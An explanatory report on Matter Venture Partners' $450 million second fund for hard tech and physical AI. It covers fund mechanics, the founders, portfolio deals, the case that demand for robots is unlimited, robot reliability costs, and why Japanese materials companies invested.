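# Matter Venture Partners' $450 million fund for physical AI

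## The fund, its founders and how its money works

Matter Venture Partners is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies making hardware, such as chips, robots and networking equipment. Its second fund, about 50% larger than its first, closed at $450 million on 16 September 2026 (Hart, 2026, *Resonac, Nitto Denko Join $450M US AI HardTech Fund*). In a Forbes article by John Koetsier on 14 October, Haomiao Huang, one of the firm's founders, presented the fund as a bet on physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the material world, chiefly through robots.

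The $450 million is committed capital, which means outside investors have promised it and Matter will call it in over several years as it finds startups to invest in. Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Infinite Demand For Robots* that the firm had "dropped" $450 million into the fund, which wrongly suggests that the money was Matter's own and has already been invested.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership. The limited partners (LPs) promise the money, and the general partner (GP), the firm that runs the fund, picks the startups and takes a share of any profit. The firm's own people usually put in some money too. All three of Matter's founding partners are also LPs, according to Venture Capital Archive, a directory of investors.

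The GP collects money from LPs through capital calls. Suppose an LP has committed $45 million, a tenth of the fund, and the GP agrees to buy $20 million of shares in a startup. The GP sends every LP a notice, and this LP wires its tenth, $2 million. Until its money is called, the LP keeps the cash and can invest it elsewhere. An LP that fails to pay usually forfeits part of its stake.

Most funds last about ten years, often with a year or two of extension. The GP makes new investments in roughly the first three to five years, then spends the rest putting more money into the companies that do well and waiting for exits. An exit is a sale of the startup or a stock market listing, which turns shares into cash that the GP can return to the LPs. Until then, any gain is on paper, based on the price a later investor paid for similar shares. A fund that closed in 2026 would normally wind up around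 2036, and hardware companies can need most of that time because they have to build factories or find someone else's to use.

The GP charges a yearly management fee, commonly about 2 percent of commitments in the early years, and keeps a share of the profit, commonly 20 percent, called carried interest. Matter's own terms are not public. MVP, an unrelated adviser with the same initials, describes the usual arrangement in a client disclosure as a 2 percent fee plus a share of profit, with fees due whether the investments make or lose money.

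Startups sell shares in successive rounds. The seed round pays for a first product or prototype, Series A for turning it into a business, and Series B for growth, with later rounds continuing through the alphabet. Each round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. A fund that buys 20 percent of a company at seed holds 16 percent after a Series A in which new investors take a fifth of the company, and 12.8 percent after a Series B on the same terms, unless it buys more shares to maintain its stake. A GP therefore reserves part of its fund for companies it has already backed. The round names are a poor guide to size. Rhoda AI, a robotics startup that Matter backed in March 2026, raised $450 million in its Series A, coincidentally the same amount as Matter's entire new fund.

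Chemistry, another young firm with an interest in physical AI, closed a $500 million second fund in November 2026, up from $350 million, as Garfinkle (2026) reported for Fortune in *Chemistry raises $500 million second fund to back physical AI*. Its partners argued over the size. HedgeCo's *Chemistry, the Two-Year-Old Early-Stage Firm From Ex-a16z, Index and Bessemer Partners* (2026) reports partner Ethan Kurzweil's reasoning that with a larger fund, the need to spend the money would conflict with the search for a great early-stage return, while a smaller fund would mean turning companies away. Chemistry plans about 30 investments of $5 million to $30 million each. Matter has published no such plan for its second fund.

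### From Kleiner Perkins to a second fund

Matter's founders came from Kleiner Perkins, the venture firm that invested early in Google and Amazon. Wen Hsieh joined Kleiner in 2006 and stayed 17 years. He has two doctorates from the California Institute of Technology. According to *Wen Hsieh*, a biography from the Slush conference, he founded a biochip startup, helped lead the semiconductor practice at the consultancy McKinsey, and then ran hard tech investing at Kleiner. His investments there included the drone maker DJI, the fuel cell company Bloom Energy and LuxVue, which Apple bought.

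Huang came to venture capital from robotics and consumer hardware. He earned a doctorate at Stanford, worked on early controllable drones and spent seven years as chief technology officer of the home security startup Kuna. He then spent four years at Kleiner, where he and Hsieh led investments in Dexterity, which makes logistics robots, and Lumafield, which makes industrial scanners. Deep Tech Week's *Haomiao Huang* describes the companies he likes as the opposite of the metaverse, because he wants to bring digital tools into the physical world rather than move people into the digital one. The third founding partner, Mel Tang, runs operations and finance and was previously chief financial officer of the doorbell camera company Ring.

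The Slush biography dates the firm to January 2023. The news came out some months later, when Hu and Lee reported for Reuters, in *Kleiner Perkins partner Wen Hsieh to launch TSMC-backed new fund*, that Hsieh and Huang were leaving Kleiner and that Hsieh was in advanced talks to raise $200 million. The prospective LPs included Kleiner and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It was a poor time to start because interest rates were rising and US venture firms had raised only $11.7 billion in the first quarter, about a sixth of the $73.8 billion they had raised in the same quarter a year earlier.

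Matter nonetheless beat its target by $100 million, closing at $300 million in March 2024, according to Private Equity International's *Matter Venture Partners*. Venture Capital Archive puts the median first fund of the period at $37 million. Hsieh called the firm "very lucky to have raised money at a tough time" in *Matter Venture Partners Announces $300M Inaugural Fund to Invest in HardTech* (2024), a notice from the firm's lawyers, Gunderson Dettmer. But few first-time managers have a famous former employer and the world's largest contract chipmaker as backers, so the result reflects the founders' connections more than investors' interest in hardware at the time.

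Accounts differ on the first fund's size and closing date. Slides that Hsieh presented in July 2025 (Matter Venture Partners, 2025) and the Slush biography both give the size as $311 million. Rounding or a few late commitments would explain the difference from other accounts. At $450 million, the second fund is 45 percent larger than the $311 million figure. Startup Intros, a site that compiles company profiles, puts the first fund's close in 2023, but the lawyers' notice is dated 28 March 2024, which fits the trade press.

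The plan for the first fund was fairly specific. InforCapital's *Matter Venture Partners Fund I* describes a fund that would buy in at large seed rounds, Series A and Series B, across six sectors:

- semiconductors
- robots
- generative AI
- manufacturing that moves back to the United States or to friendly countries
- the building blocks of energy systems
- automation for the life sciences

By mid-2024 the firm had backed eight companies, none of them Chinese, according to Nikkei's interview with Hsieh, *VC Kleiner Perkins and Japanese trading house Sojitz among other investors*. It had also taken no money from Chinese companies.

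### Hard tech and physical AI

Matter invests in what it calls hard tech, meaning startups whose products depend on new hardware, science or engineering and not on software alone. The firm argues that venture capital developed around software and has never found a reliable way to fund anything else. A software company can ship a first version within weeks and copy it for almost nothing, but a hardware company has to build a prototype and then find out whether a factory can make ten thousand of them at a price customers will pay, by which point it has spent a lot of its investors' money. Matter says it helps startups during this stage by finding early customers and introducing them to manufacturers.

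In practice the firm applies the term loosely. F4 Fund's *Matter Venture Partners*, an automated research brief, lists purely software-based companies among those Matter will not back. Yet Matter led a $50 million round for ChipAgents, whose software is a team of AI agents that help engineers design chips. ChipAgents sells to the chip industry, where Hsieh has spent much of his career, and he joined its board. It might be fairer to say that Matter backs companies whose customers or products are physical, and makes exceptions for people it understands.

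Physical AI is the newer and looser term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia (and is not Matter's Huang), did much to popularise it. Vullinghs (2026), in *Why the ChatGPT moment for robotics won't be a moment*, quotes him at the CES trade show in January 2026 on machines that "understand, reason and act in the real world." In its strict sense, the term describes a real technical difference. A conventional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and misses the part in front of it if that part is a few centimetres out of place. A robot with physical AI looks at the part, works out where it is and adjusts its movement.

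Investors often extend the term to the chips and machines behind such robots, and sometimes further. Kristina Shen, a partner at Chemistry, counts drug discovery as an extension of physical AI because she sees a wet laboratory as the place where a model meets the real world. By that standard, almost anything that involves physical matter would qualify. An optical chip that moves data between servers is hard tech by any definition, but it is physical AI only in the broader sense, because most of those servers will never control a robot.

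### Chips in September, robots in October

Public descriptions of Matter's second fund changed within a month. The September reports were about chips. 東方財富網's *日本半导体材料商投资人工智能硬件基金* (2026), a Chinese brief that cites the Japanese business daily Nikkei, describes it as the firm's second hard tech fund, focused on makers of chips and other AI hardware. The Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *AI卡在硬體！日材料雙雄攜手台積電、廣達押注矽谷新創公司*, which also relays the Japanese press, adds that Matter wanted startups that could make graphics processors use less energy, move data faster between processors and memory, and cut waste in data centers. In the same report, Hsieh said he worried more about running out of energy than about the shortage of memory chips. Robots came up only in connection with Path Robotics, a maker of welding robots that Matter had backed earlier.

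The emphasis had shifted by October, when Koetsier described the fund as a bet on physical AI and hard tech and devoted most of the article to Huang's argument that demand for robots is infinite. The list of sectors is still broad: semiconductors, robotics, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. Of these, only quantum computing is missing from the first fund's plan and from Hart's September list, which has AI infrastructure instead.

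Reuters reported in 2023 that the founders planned to back AI and robotics "with real-world applications", and robots were one of the six sectors in 2024, so this doesn't seem to be a chip fund that changed its label when robots became fashionable. The September and October accounts probably differ because each partner described the part of the portfolio he knows best. The September news was that Japanese suppliers of chip materials had joined as LPs, and the partner quoted was Hsieh, the semiconductor specialist. In October, Huang, whose background is in drones and robots, spoke to an interviewer who regularly writes about robots. Neither account gives the split, so the share of the $450 million that will go to robots is unknown.

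### Which fund bought which company

The firm's recent deals offer a hint. F4 Fund's brief and Founder Lodge's *Matter Venture Partners*, a database entry, between them date these investments:

| Company | Business | Date | Round and Matter's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostate AI | Biotechnology | July 2024 | Type of round not given; took part |
| Path Robotics | Welding robots | October 2024 | Series D; led |
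| Tacta Systems | Robots that learn tasks | June 2025 | Type of round not given; took part |
| Rhoda AI | Robots that learn tasks | March 2026 | Series A; took part |
| Eridu | Data center networking | March 2026 | Series A; co-led |
| Anvil Robotics | Robotics | April 2026 | Seed; led, after a pre-seed check in 2025 |
| OpenLight | Optical chips | April 2026 | Series A-1; led |
| TYLSemi | Parts for custom AI chips | July 2026 | Early stage; led |
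| Strutt | Personal mobility devices | August 2026 | Took part |

Of the six deals from 2026, three are in data center hardware and two are in robots. This mix is closer to the September description than to the October one, though the count is crude because it ignores how much Matter invested in each deal. In the Path Robotics round, Matter also invested well past the Series B limit in its original plan.

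Every deal in the table came before the second fund closed, and F4 Fund's brief attributes the 2026 deals to the first fund. That is probably right for most of them, but it is an assumption. Research for the brief ended on 29 August, before the close, when there was only one fund to assign deals to. A fund closes when it stops admitting LPs, but many funds admit a first group of LPs months earlier and start investing at once. A deal from the summer of 2026 could therefore belong to either fund, or to both.

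Two of the older names on Matter's portfolio page, Lumafield and the orthodontics company LightForce, began as Kleiner Perkins investments, and Hsieh kept his board seats when he left Kleiner. The 2025 slides list Matter's own companies and earlier Kleiner ones under a single heading, so a success among them may reflect the partners' judgment without having earned Matter's LPs any money.

Matter has not publicly said which of its funds made each investment. Its investments in Path Robotics, Rhoda AI, Eridu and other companies show how the firm chooses and what it is willing to pay for, but none is known to have come from the $450 million fund. Some firms do disclose this. Voyager Ventures' *Voyager Closes $275M Fund II to Invest in the Foundational Industries* (2026), which announced a comparable second fund, named three companies the fund had already invested in.

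## The argument that demand for robots is unlimited

Huang's case for physical AI, as Koetsier summarised it in October, goes roughly like this:

1. Software agents can research, draft and plan, but people still have to do the physical work.
2. Engineers can design a chip almost entirely in software, and a fab (a chip factory) will then make it reliably, as many times as they like.
3. Most other complex objects have no fab. Nobody can send off a digital design for one and count on getting perfect copies back.
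4. Robots run by AI could become that missing fab. They could also take orders at home, so that people would "prompt" a robot to vacuum the house much as they now prompt a chatbot for an essay.
5. Demand for such robots is therefore infinite.

The conclusion follows only if robots also become cheap and reliable enough for people to buy, and most of the disagreement about robots in 2026 is about whether they will. The earlier claims also need some checking.

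### Planning a task and handling an object

The claim that AI agents can only plan is less true than it was a year ago. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at the company, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The painting was very good by the fifth iteration, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier language models mostly gave a high-level instruction, such as to fetch a rag, and left the movement to a smaller model trained for robots. Astra chose the gripper's exact positions itself, but it had to stop for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most jobs.

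Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, an academic benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models designed specifically for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes the lead to tasks that need "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements like putting tubes into a rack, so another model would have led if the benchmark had included a few more tasks of that kind.

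A November test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed the same split. Nine language models took turns controlling a virtual copy of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the newest Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. When the robot managed to lift a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

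Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with real arms, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI bill of $164 per attempt. The researchers then let it send several commands at once and adjust its own speed. It succeeded every time, in about four minutes, for just under $13. That is still far too expensive for such a simple task, but the cost fell by more than 90 percent without a better model.

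So Huang is right that there is a gap, but it is no longer between thinking and acting, because general models can now direct a robot's movements. They fail mostly at grasping and precise contact. Anthropic similarly reported in June that its latest models still had trouble getting a robot dog to move a beach ball precisely.

### How far the chip analogy goes

A fab works because every customer accepts the same process. The fab publishes design rules, such as how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one, and software checks each design against them before production starts. The fab builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer, using light to print each layer's pattern. Very different chips can go through the same machines and largely the same steps, with only the patterns changed. Some chips still come out faulty, so the manufacturer tests for defects and throws the bad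 ones away.

Parts of this already exist outside the chip industry. A machine shop can cut a metal bracket from a digital file, and a 3D printer can build a plastic one. These methods work well when one process shapes one material. But a dishwasher contains steel, rubber, wire and plastic parts, and someone has to assemble them. Hoses bend, screws go in crooked, and no common set of design rules covers all of it, so a manufacturer usually sets up a separate assembly line for each product.

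The analogy fits best in what manufacturers call high-mix production. SK Gupta, who founded the robotics company GrayMatter, explained the term in an interview with The Early VC from 2025 or earlier. Cars and electronics are made in large enough numbers to justify programming each robot by hand, without AI, but aircraft and ships are not. A robot that could look at a new part and work out what to do would be valuable for making those. Gupta has pursued something like this since a master's thesis in about 1989 on getting a computer to work out from a 3D model how to machine a part. The idea of a general-purpose fab is therefore old, but AI might now be good enough to run one.

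But the comparison has a problem that better AI doesn't obviously solve. A fab is reliable because its engineers have removed nearly all variation by filtering the air, using uniform wafers and repeating the same steps. An AI-driven robot is only worth its extra cost where variation remains, since a conventional robot is cheaper and more dependable everywhere else. Huang's robots would therefore have to match a fab's consistency under the conditions that fabs were designed to avoid. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warns in *Investing in Mind Robotics* that "Micron tolerances don't care about confidence intervals" and that a mistake in the physical world is rarely reversible. The firm was explaining its investment in a robotics company, so it had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

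Two Chinese deployments show how far robots have got. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, says in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that it needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running, then one to two weeks for each copy. As at a chip fab, most of the work goes into the first unit, but copying a workstation is closer to reordering the same chip than to sending in a new design. Galbot has a robot that takes boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse, and the company had to retrain it for every new item. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the robot took around 40 seconds per box during a visit in May. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

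### What a failure costs

Suppose a robot loads 500 parts a day into a machine. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, it fails five times a day. At 99.9 percent, it fails once every two days. Each time, someone has to notice the failure, walk over, clear the jam and restart the robot, which might take five minutes.

| Success rate | Failures at 500 cycles a day | Human time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
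| 52% | 240 a day | 20 hours a day |
| 99% | 5 a day | 25 minutes a day |
| 99.9% | 1 every 2 days | 2.5 minutes a day |
| 99.99% | 1 every 20 days | 15 seconds a day |

The 52 percent success rate is a real result, but it comes from harder and more varied work. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. The startup Physical Intelligence did 10 of them within three and a half months, which surprised Holson. According to Understanding AI, its robot succeeded 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them.

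At 99 percent, the robot still saves most of a worker's day if someone is nearby and a failure means nothing worse than a dropped box. In theory, one attendant on an eight-hour shift could look after 19 such robots. In practice it would be fewer, because some failures would overlap. The attendant also couldn't do much other work, since they would have to stay within reach all day. At 99.9 percent, the same attendant could in theory cover about 190 robots, so the improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth a great deal to a large factory but not much to a small one with a single robot.

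The cost also depends on what breaks. If each failure ruins a $300 part, five failures cost $1,500 a day, far more than the wage the robot was supposed to save. Failures also add up when robots work in sequence. If a product passes through ten robots and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 48 of the day's 500 products will hit a failure. Even at 99.9 percent each, the line stops about five times a day.

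The Economist's November 2026 survey of the field, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, treats reliability as the main obstacle to commercial use. Getting a robot to do a task once is much easier than getting it to do the task hundreds of times a day for years, and dust, grease or weather can make it harder still. Some companies get around the problem by paying workers in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of delivery robots and take control when one gets stuck. This can be good business, but it partly moves the labor to a cheaper country.

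Videos of robots are weak evidence for any of this, because they may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Second Thoughts made this point in an essay apparently from 2025, and it still applies.

### Wanting a robot and buying one

"Infinite demand" describes what people want, but what they buy also depends on the price and how well the robot works. A family that wants a robot to do the laundry might pay $3,000 for one but not $50,000, and might refuse it at any price if it ruined a shirt every week.

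Robot prices, at least, are falling, which helps Huang's case. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, has an early humanoid that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. The Economist's survey also reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000 at the same exchange rate). Some of that drop may come from customers choosing smaller models, which would lower the average even if no single robot got cheaper.

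Sales have grown quickly from a small base. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (4 December 2026).

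Most of these robots do not do the kind of work Huang has in mind. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year is:

- more than 60 percent for entertainment, data collection and research
- about 19 percent for service and guidance, such as greeting visitors
- 13 percent for manufacturing
- 5 percent for warehouses and logistics

So about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. The third-quarter growth came mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Counterpoint's analyst Ethan Qi said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth expected in the first half of 2027. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, says that "industrial and commercial" uses made up over 70 percent of shipments. The two firms' accounts are consistent only if "commercial" includes robots used commercially to dance or greet people,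 which it probably does. IDC (2026), a third firm, is closer to Counterpoint. In April it attributed more than 85 percent of deployments to performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

Manufacturers' forecasts call for even more caution. In July, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint counted just over 14,000 AgiBot humanoids shipped by the end of September.

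The market for ordinary factory robots is much bigger and much duller. Factories installed just over 600,000 of them in 2025, up 11 percent, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, the industry's trade body, forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, which is growth of about 7 percent a year after 2026. In 2025, installations fell 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany. Buyers evidently still have limited budgets and cut back in a bad year. According to a Colossus essay written by mid-2025, only two kinds of robot had sold widely, industrial arms and robot vacuums, even though investors had put $26 billion over the previous decade into US companies trying to take robots into new markets.

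Huang could fairly reply that markets for new machines look small until someone makes a good enough one, as happened with drones. Reyk Knuhtsen, who leads robotics research at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, told Schneider in *The Robots Are Here* that a competent drone cost about $20,000 before 2013. Then DJI, which Hsieh backed at Kleiner, released the Phantom, which was unstable and flew for as little as ten minutes but cost a fraction of that. Knuhtsen said DJI's revenue jumped from about $4 million to $130 million in 2013. A forecast based on 2012 drone sales would have missed this growth.

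*Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, a January 2026 essay by McCormick and Beard, describes why optimists expect a much bigger market. The optimists reason that labor is a market of about $25 trillion, limited by what people cost and how reliable they are, and that cheap robots would set off a "Jevons Paradox for labor". The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines used it more efficiently, because so many new uses became worthwhile. Similarly, a homeowner who would never hire a person to sort the garage might have a robot do it.

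This could well happen, but demand would still be finite, because robots need energy, land and materials, which would become scarcer as robots multiplied. Robot manufacturers also might not get rich. An Economist editorial from late November, republished in Spanish as Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), compares the possible outcome to farming. Output could soar while prices fell even faster, until whole industries nearly vanished as a share of the economy. This matters more to a venture fund than the number of robots, because the fund earns money only if its companies can keep some of the value they create.

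Unitree's results and share price are an early warning. Its revenue rose 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026, but its profit excluding one-off items fell 19 percent as it spent more on research and sales. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that its shares jumped more than 400 percent on their first day of trading in August and later lost over half their peak value.

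### China's lead in hardware

Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global figures in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Their advantage comes largely from suppliers that already made similar parts for other products. One company made motors for vacuum cleaners, then for car steering, and then for robot hands, according to Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. A subsidiary of a heated towel rail maker will supply joint parts to a leading North American humanoid company. Robot parts are still a tiny share of sales for most of these firms, often below 1 percent, so they can wait for the market to grow.

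Schneider concludes that better AI can't compensate American companies for supply chains that make their robots far more expensive to build. The reasoning is that AI models are much easier to move than factories, so if every manufacturer can get a good model, the one with the cheapest robot body will win. Astra ran on a cheap arm, and language models can steer a simulated Unitree robot as easily as an American one.

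The argument is weaker if the best models stay exclusive to a few companies, or if robots become so productive that their purchase price hardly matters. If an American robot costs $30,000 more than its Chinese rival and lasts five years, the difference is $6,000 a year. That would matter little to a factory if the robot did a full-time worker's job, but much more if it worked at a quarter of the speed. China's share is also much lower in conventional factory robots. Foreign brands held 45 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, and their installations there grew by 27 percent, compared with 15 percent for domestic brands, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026).

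Matter had backed no Chinese companies as of mid-2024. If its second fund also backs none, the fund's robotics startups will either pay more for their parts or buy from the companies that supply their competitors.

### Small steps or a sudden leap

People who work on robots disagree widely about how fast this will go. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told The Economist that a robot that can assemble copies of itself is less than two years away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that two-legged robots would be doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028. UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026) recounts that a year earlier Clark had thought results from Amazon's warehouses should lower short-term expectations for such robots, though he allowed that truly general AI would change that.

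The Economist's editorial cites a measure by which the physical abilities of language models connected to robots double every two months. At that rate, they would improve 64-fold in a year. But the estimate is only as reliable as the test used to measure those abilities, and the RoboDojo result shows how much a robot's score can depend on the choice of tasks.

Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots and co-wrote the January essay, argues that no single breakthrough will make robots useful everywhere. He ranks jobs by how much they vary, from a robot repeating one recorded movement to a McDonald's worker moving between the grill, the fryer and the till every few minutes. Most jobs lie in between, and a company can start with the easier ones and learn from each installation. Standard Bots sells to factories today, so a theory of gradual progress suits its business, just as the idea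 of a leap suits a research lab. Niko Ciminelli, an investor who advises SemiAnalysis, also expects gradual progress and told Schneider that mobile robots able to do rough handling work would be widely available in two to four years. Understanding AI is more pessimistic and expects robots to take many years, perhaps decades, to match human workers.

Results on Holson's challenges support both sides. Physical Intelligence completed most of the tasks on his first list within months. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which included making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of those harder tasks.

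Forecasts also differ on where robots will catch on first. In an editorial, The Economist says it expects this to be the home, where many chores are simple and need little strength, and reports that experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes within 5 to 15 years. In The Business Times' *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'*, Sanjay Sarma, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says he thinks homes are harder than factories because they change constantly and require a finer touch. In the same article, Jianghao Huo, who develops home robots at the Chinese company Dreame, puts large-scale use of humanoids in homes more than two to three years away. The Economist and Sarma could both be right, because homes are harder to work in, but mistakes there usually matter less and chores can be done slowly.

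Even a sudden leap in robots' ability would probably reach the economy slowly. OpenAI could give millions of people a new chatbot overnight, but someone has to build each robot, ship it and fit it into a workplace. The editorial notes that self-driving cars are already spreading more slowly than the technology allows, because local authorities hesitate and taxi drivers object.

### Filling vacancies or replacing workers

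Investors in robots usually talk about jobs that nobody wants. In its July 2025 slides, Matter Venture Partners describes a portfolio company as solving the "labor gap" in critical domestic manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics expects labor shortages to drive demand in rich countries that want to bring factories back and in China, where the population is aging.

This is a good reason to buy robots, but it is hard to reconcile with infinite demand, because a labor gap closes once robots fill the open jobs. To approach the $25 trillion that McCormick and Beard mention, robots would have to do work that people are now paid for. Ciminelli, who is more direct about this than most investors, told Schneider that a robot is "absolutely replacing someone you'd otherwise have needed", though usually in harsh, badly paid jobs that Western employers struggle to fill.

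In practice one may lead to the other. A factory that can't find a welder buys a robot, learns what it costs to run, and a few years later buys a second one instead of replacing a welder who retires. No one is laid off, but the factory has one fewer job to fill. The Economist's editorial predicts that the effects will go further, and warns that building, electrical work and plumbing may not be safe either for office workers who plan to retrain. It also says the outcome could be milder, with people supervising and maintaining the robots, as farmers do with tractors, and customers still preferring a human for some kinds of work.

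If robots start to replace workers in large numbers, politics could limit demand before technology or price does. Bill Gates has proposed reserving certain jobs for humans. The editorial predicts that such ideas will become more tempting once manual jobs are no longer safe from AI, but that opposition is unlikely to be strong enough to stop robots altogether.

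## Why chip and materials companies put money in

Most of the LPs named in reports are industrial companies that could supply Matter's startups, buy from them or develop products with them. These companies, known as strategic LPs, want a return but also invest to meet startups. 东方财富网, citing Nikkei, says three Japanese companies joined the second fund to find partners in AI. They are the materials makers Resonac and Nitto Denko and the trading house Sojitz.

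### Who the backers are

| LP | Business | Evidence for the first fund | Evidence for the second fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Makes chips to order | Nikkei, as a major investor | 聯合新聞網; also on Koetsier's list |
| Kleiner Perkins | Venture capital | Nikkei, as a major investor | Koetsier's list |
| ASML | Machines that print chip patterns | Biography of a Matter investor | Koetsier's list |
| Quanta | Servers and laptops | Same biography | 聯合新聞網 |
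| Sojitz | Trading | Nikkei, through its US subsidiary | 东方财富网 |
| Resonac | Chip materials | None | 东方财富网, 聯合新聞網, Hart |
| Nitto Denko | Tapes, films and chip materials | None | 东方财富网, 聯合新聞網, Hart |

The evidence of investment in the second fund is strongest for the Japanese companies. Koetsier's list does not show which fund each investor backed, and it may repeat the firm's older backers. The NTU Biodesign biography listed TSMC, ASML, Quanta and Kleiner Perkins when Matter had only its first $300 million. The Taiwanese report lists TSMC and Quanta alongside the new Japanese investors, so those two probably invested again. ASML's participation is less certain.

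None of the amounts is public. These seven may not be the largest investors, since the first fund took money from the investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board and from Middle Eastern family offices, which manage rich families' money.

### What a strategic LP is paying for

Suppose a materials company commits $10 million and the fund triples it over ten years. The general partner takes a fifth of the $20 million profit, which leaves the company $16 million, or $1.6 million a year. By comparison, Resonac decided in March 2024 to spend 15 billion yen, about $100 million at the time, to make more of two packaging materials. For a company of that size, one good supply contract could easily be worth more than the return on the fund. Hart thinks this is why Resonac and Nitto Denko invested, though neither company has said so.

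To win that contract, a supplier has to reach the chip company before it chooses the films and adhesives for a new product. The chip company then spends months testing whether the finished package survives heat and repeated use. After that it is reluctant to switch, because a different film would mean repeating many of the tests. A supplier that first hears about the product then usually has to wait for the next generation. Hart thinks Matter could give Resonac three to five years' notice of what new chips will need, if the timing works.

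That notice would have to come through the GP. Matter employs Albert Lee as head of strategic relationships to connect LPs with startups, according to F4 Fund's brief. It also has offices in Japan and Taiwan. An introduction may lead to a supply deal or a joint project to design a material or part. The LP can also invest directly in the startup, alongside the fund. Often the meeting will lead to neither, but a supplier can still learn how designs are changing, even from a startup that later fails.

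Other funds offer much the same thing. In *Mitsui Kinzoku Backs Emerald Fund to Tap Global Startup Innovation* (2026), the Swiss venture firm Emerald Technology Ventures describes what its thirteenth Japanese LP, the metals and materials maker Mitsui Kinzoku, will receive. It promises a selection of startups, pilot projects, joint development and manufacturing partnerships. This is advertising, so although it is good evidence of what industrial LPs want, it is poor evidence that they get it.

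Resonac's predecessor, Showa Denko, also invested in such funds. FinSMEs reported that it was a limited partner in the second fund of Phoenix Venture Partners (PVP), a Californian firm that invests only in advanced materials, and Global Venturing's *PVP closes third fund* lists it as an investor in the next one. The repeat investment suggests that Showa Denko found the first one useful, although neither report describes what it gained.

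### Resonac's films and its laboratory

Showa Denko and Hitachi Chemical merged to form Resonac. Much of its chip business is in the back end of manufacturing, where companies connect finished pieces of silicon, stack them and enclose them in a package. Two of its products are especially important for AI.

The first is non-conductive film, a glue for stacked memory. An AI processor must receive data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so memory makers stack thin chips, often 8 or 12, and run vertical wires through them. Tiny bumps of solder join each chip to the one below. The manufacturer puts film between the chips, then applies heat and pressure. The solder melts and connects the chips electrically, while the film softens, fills the space around the bumps and hardens. The film must not conduct electricity, because current would leak from one bump to the next. If the film comes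 loose or traps air, connections can break. If each of 12 bonds works 99 percent of the time, about 11 percent of stacks will have a fault, and each faulty stack wastes a dozen chips.

The second product, a thermal interface material, carries heat away from a processor, which slows down when it gets too hot. The material fills microscopic gaps between the processor and the metal lid above it. These gaps would otherwise hold air, which conducts heat badly. The temperature difference across the material is the power passing through it multiplied by its thermal resistance. For a 1,000-watt processor and a resistance of 0.02 degrees Celsius per watt, the difference is 20 degrees. Halving the resistance would make the processor 10 degrees cooler without any change to the fans or pumps.

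Demand for both materials has grown quickly. Resonac's 2024 investment was meant to raise output to 3.5 to 5 times its previous level, and customers were already using both materials in high-performance chips, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Resonac Accelerates Capacity With New ¥15B Investments*. Hidehito Takahashi, Resonac's chief executive, does not seem very worried about new Chinese competitors. He told Bloomberg (2025) that the market for back-end materials is small and the materials are "tedious" to develop, so China would probably work on its own chipmaking machines first.

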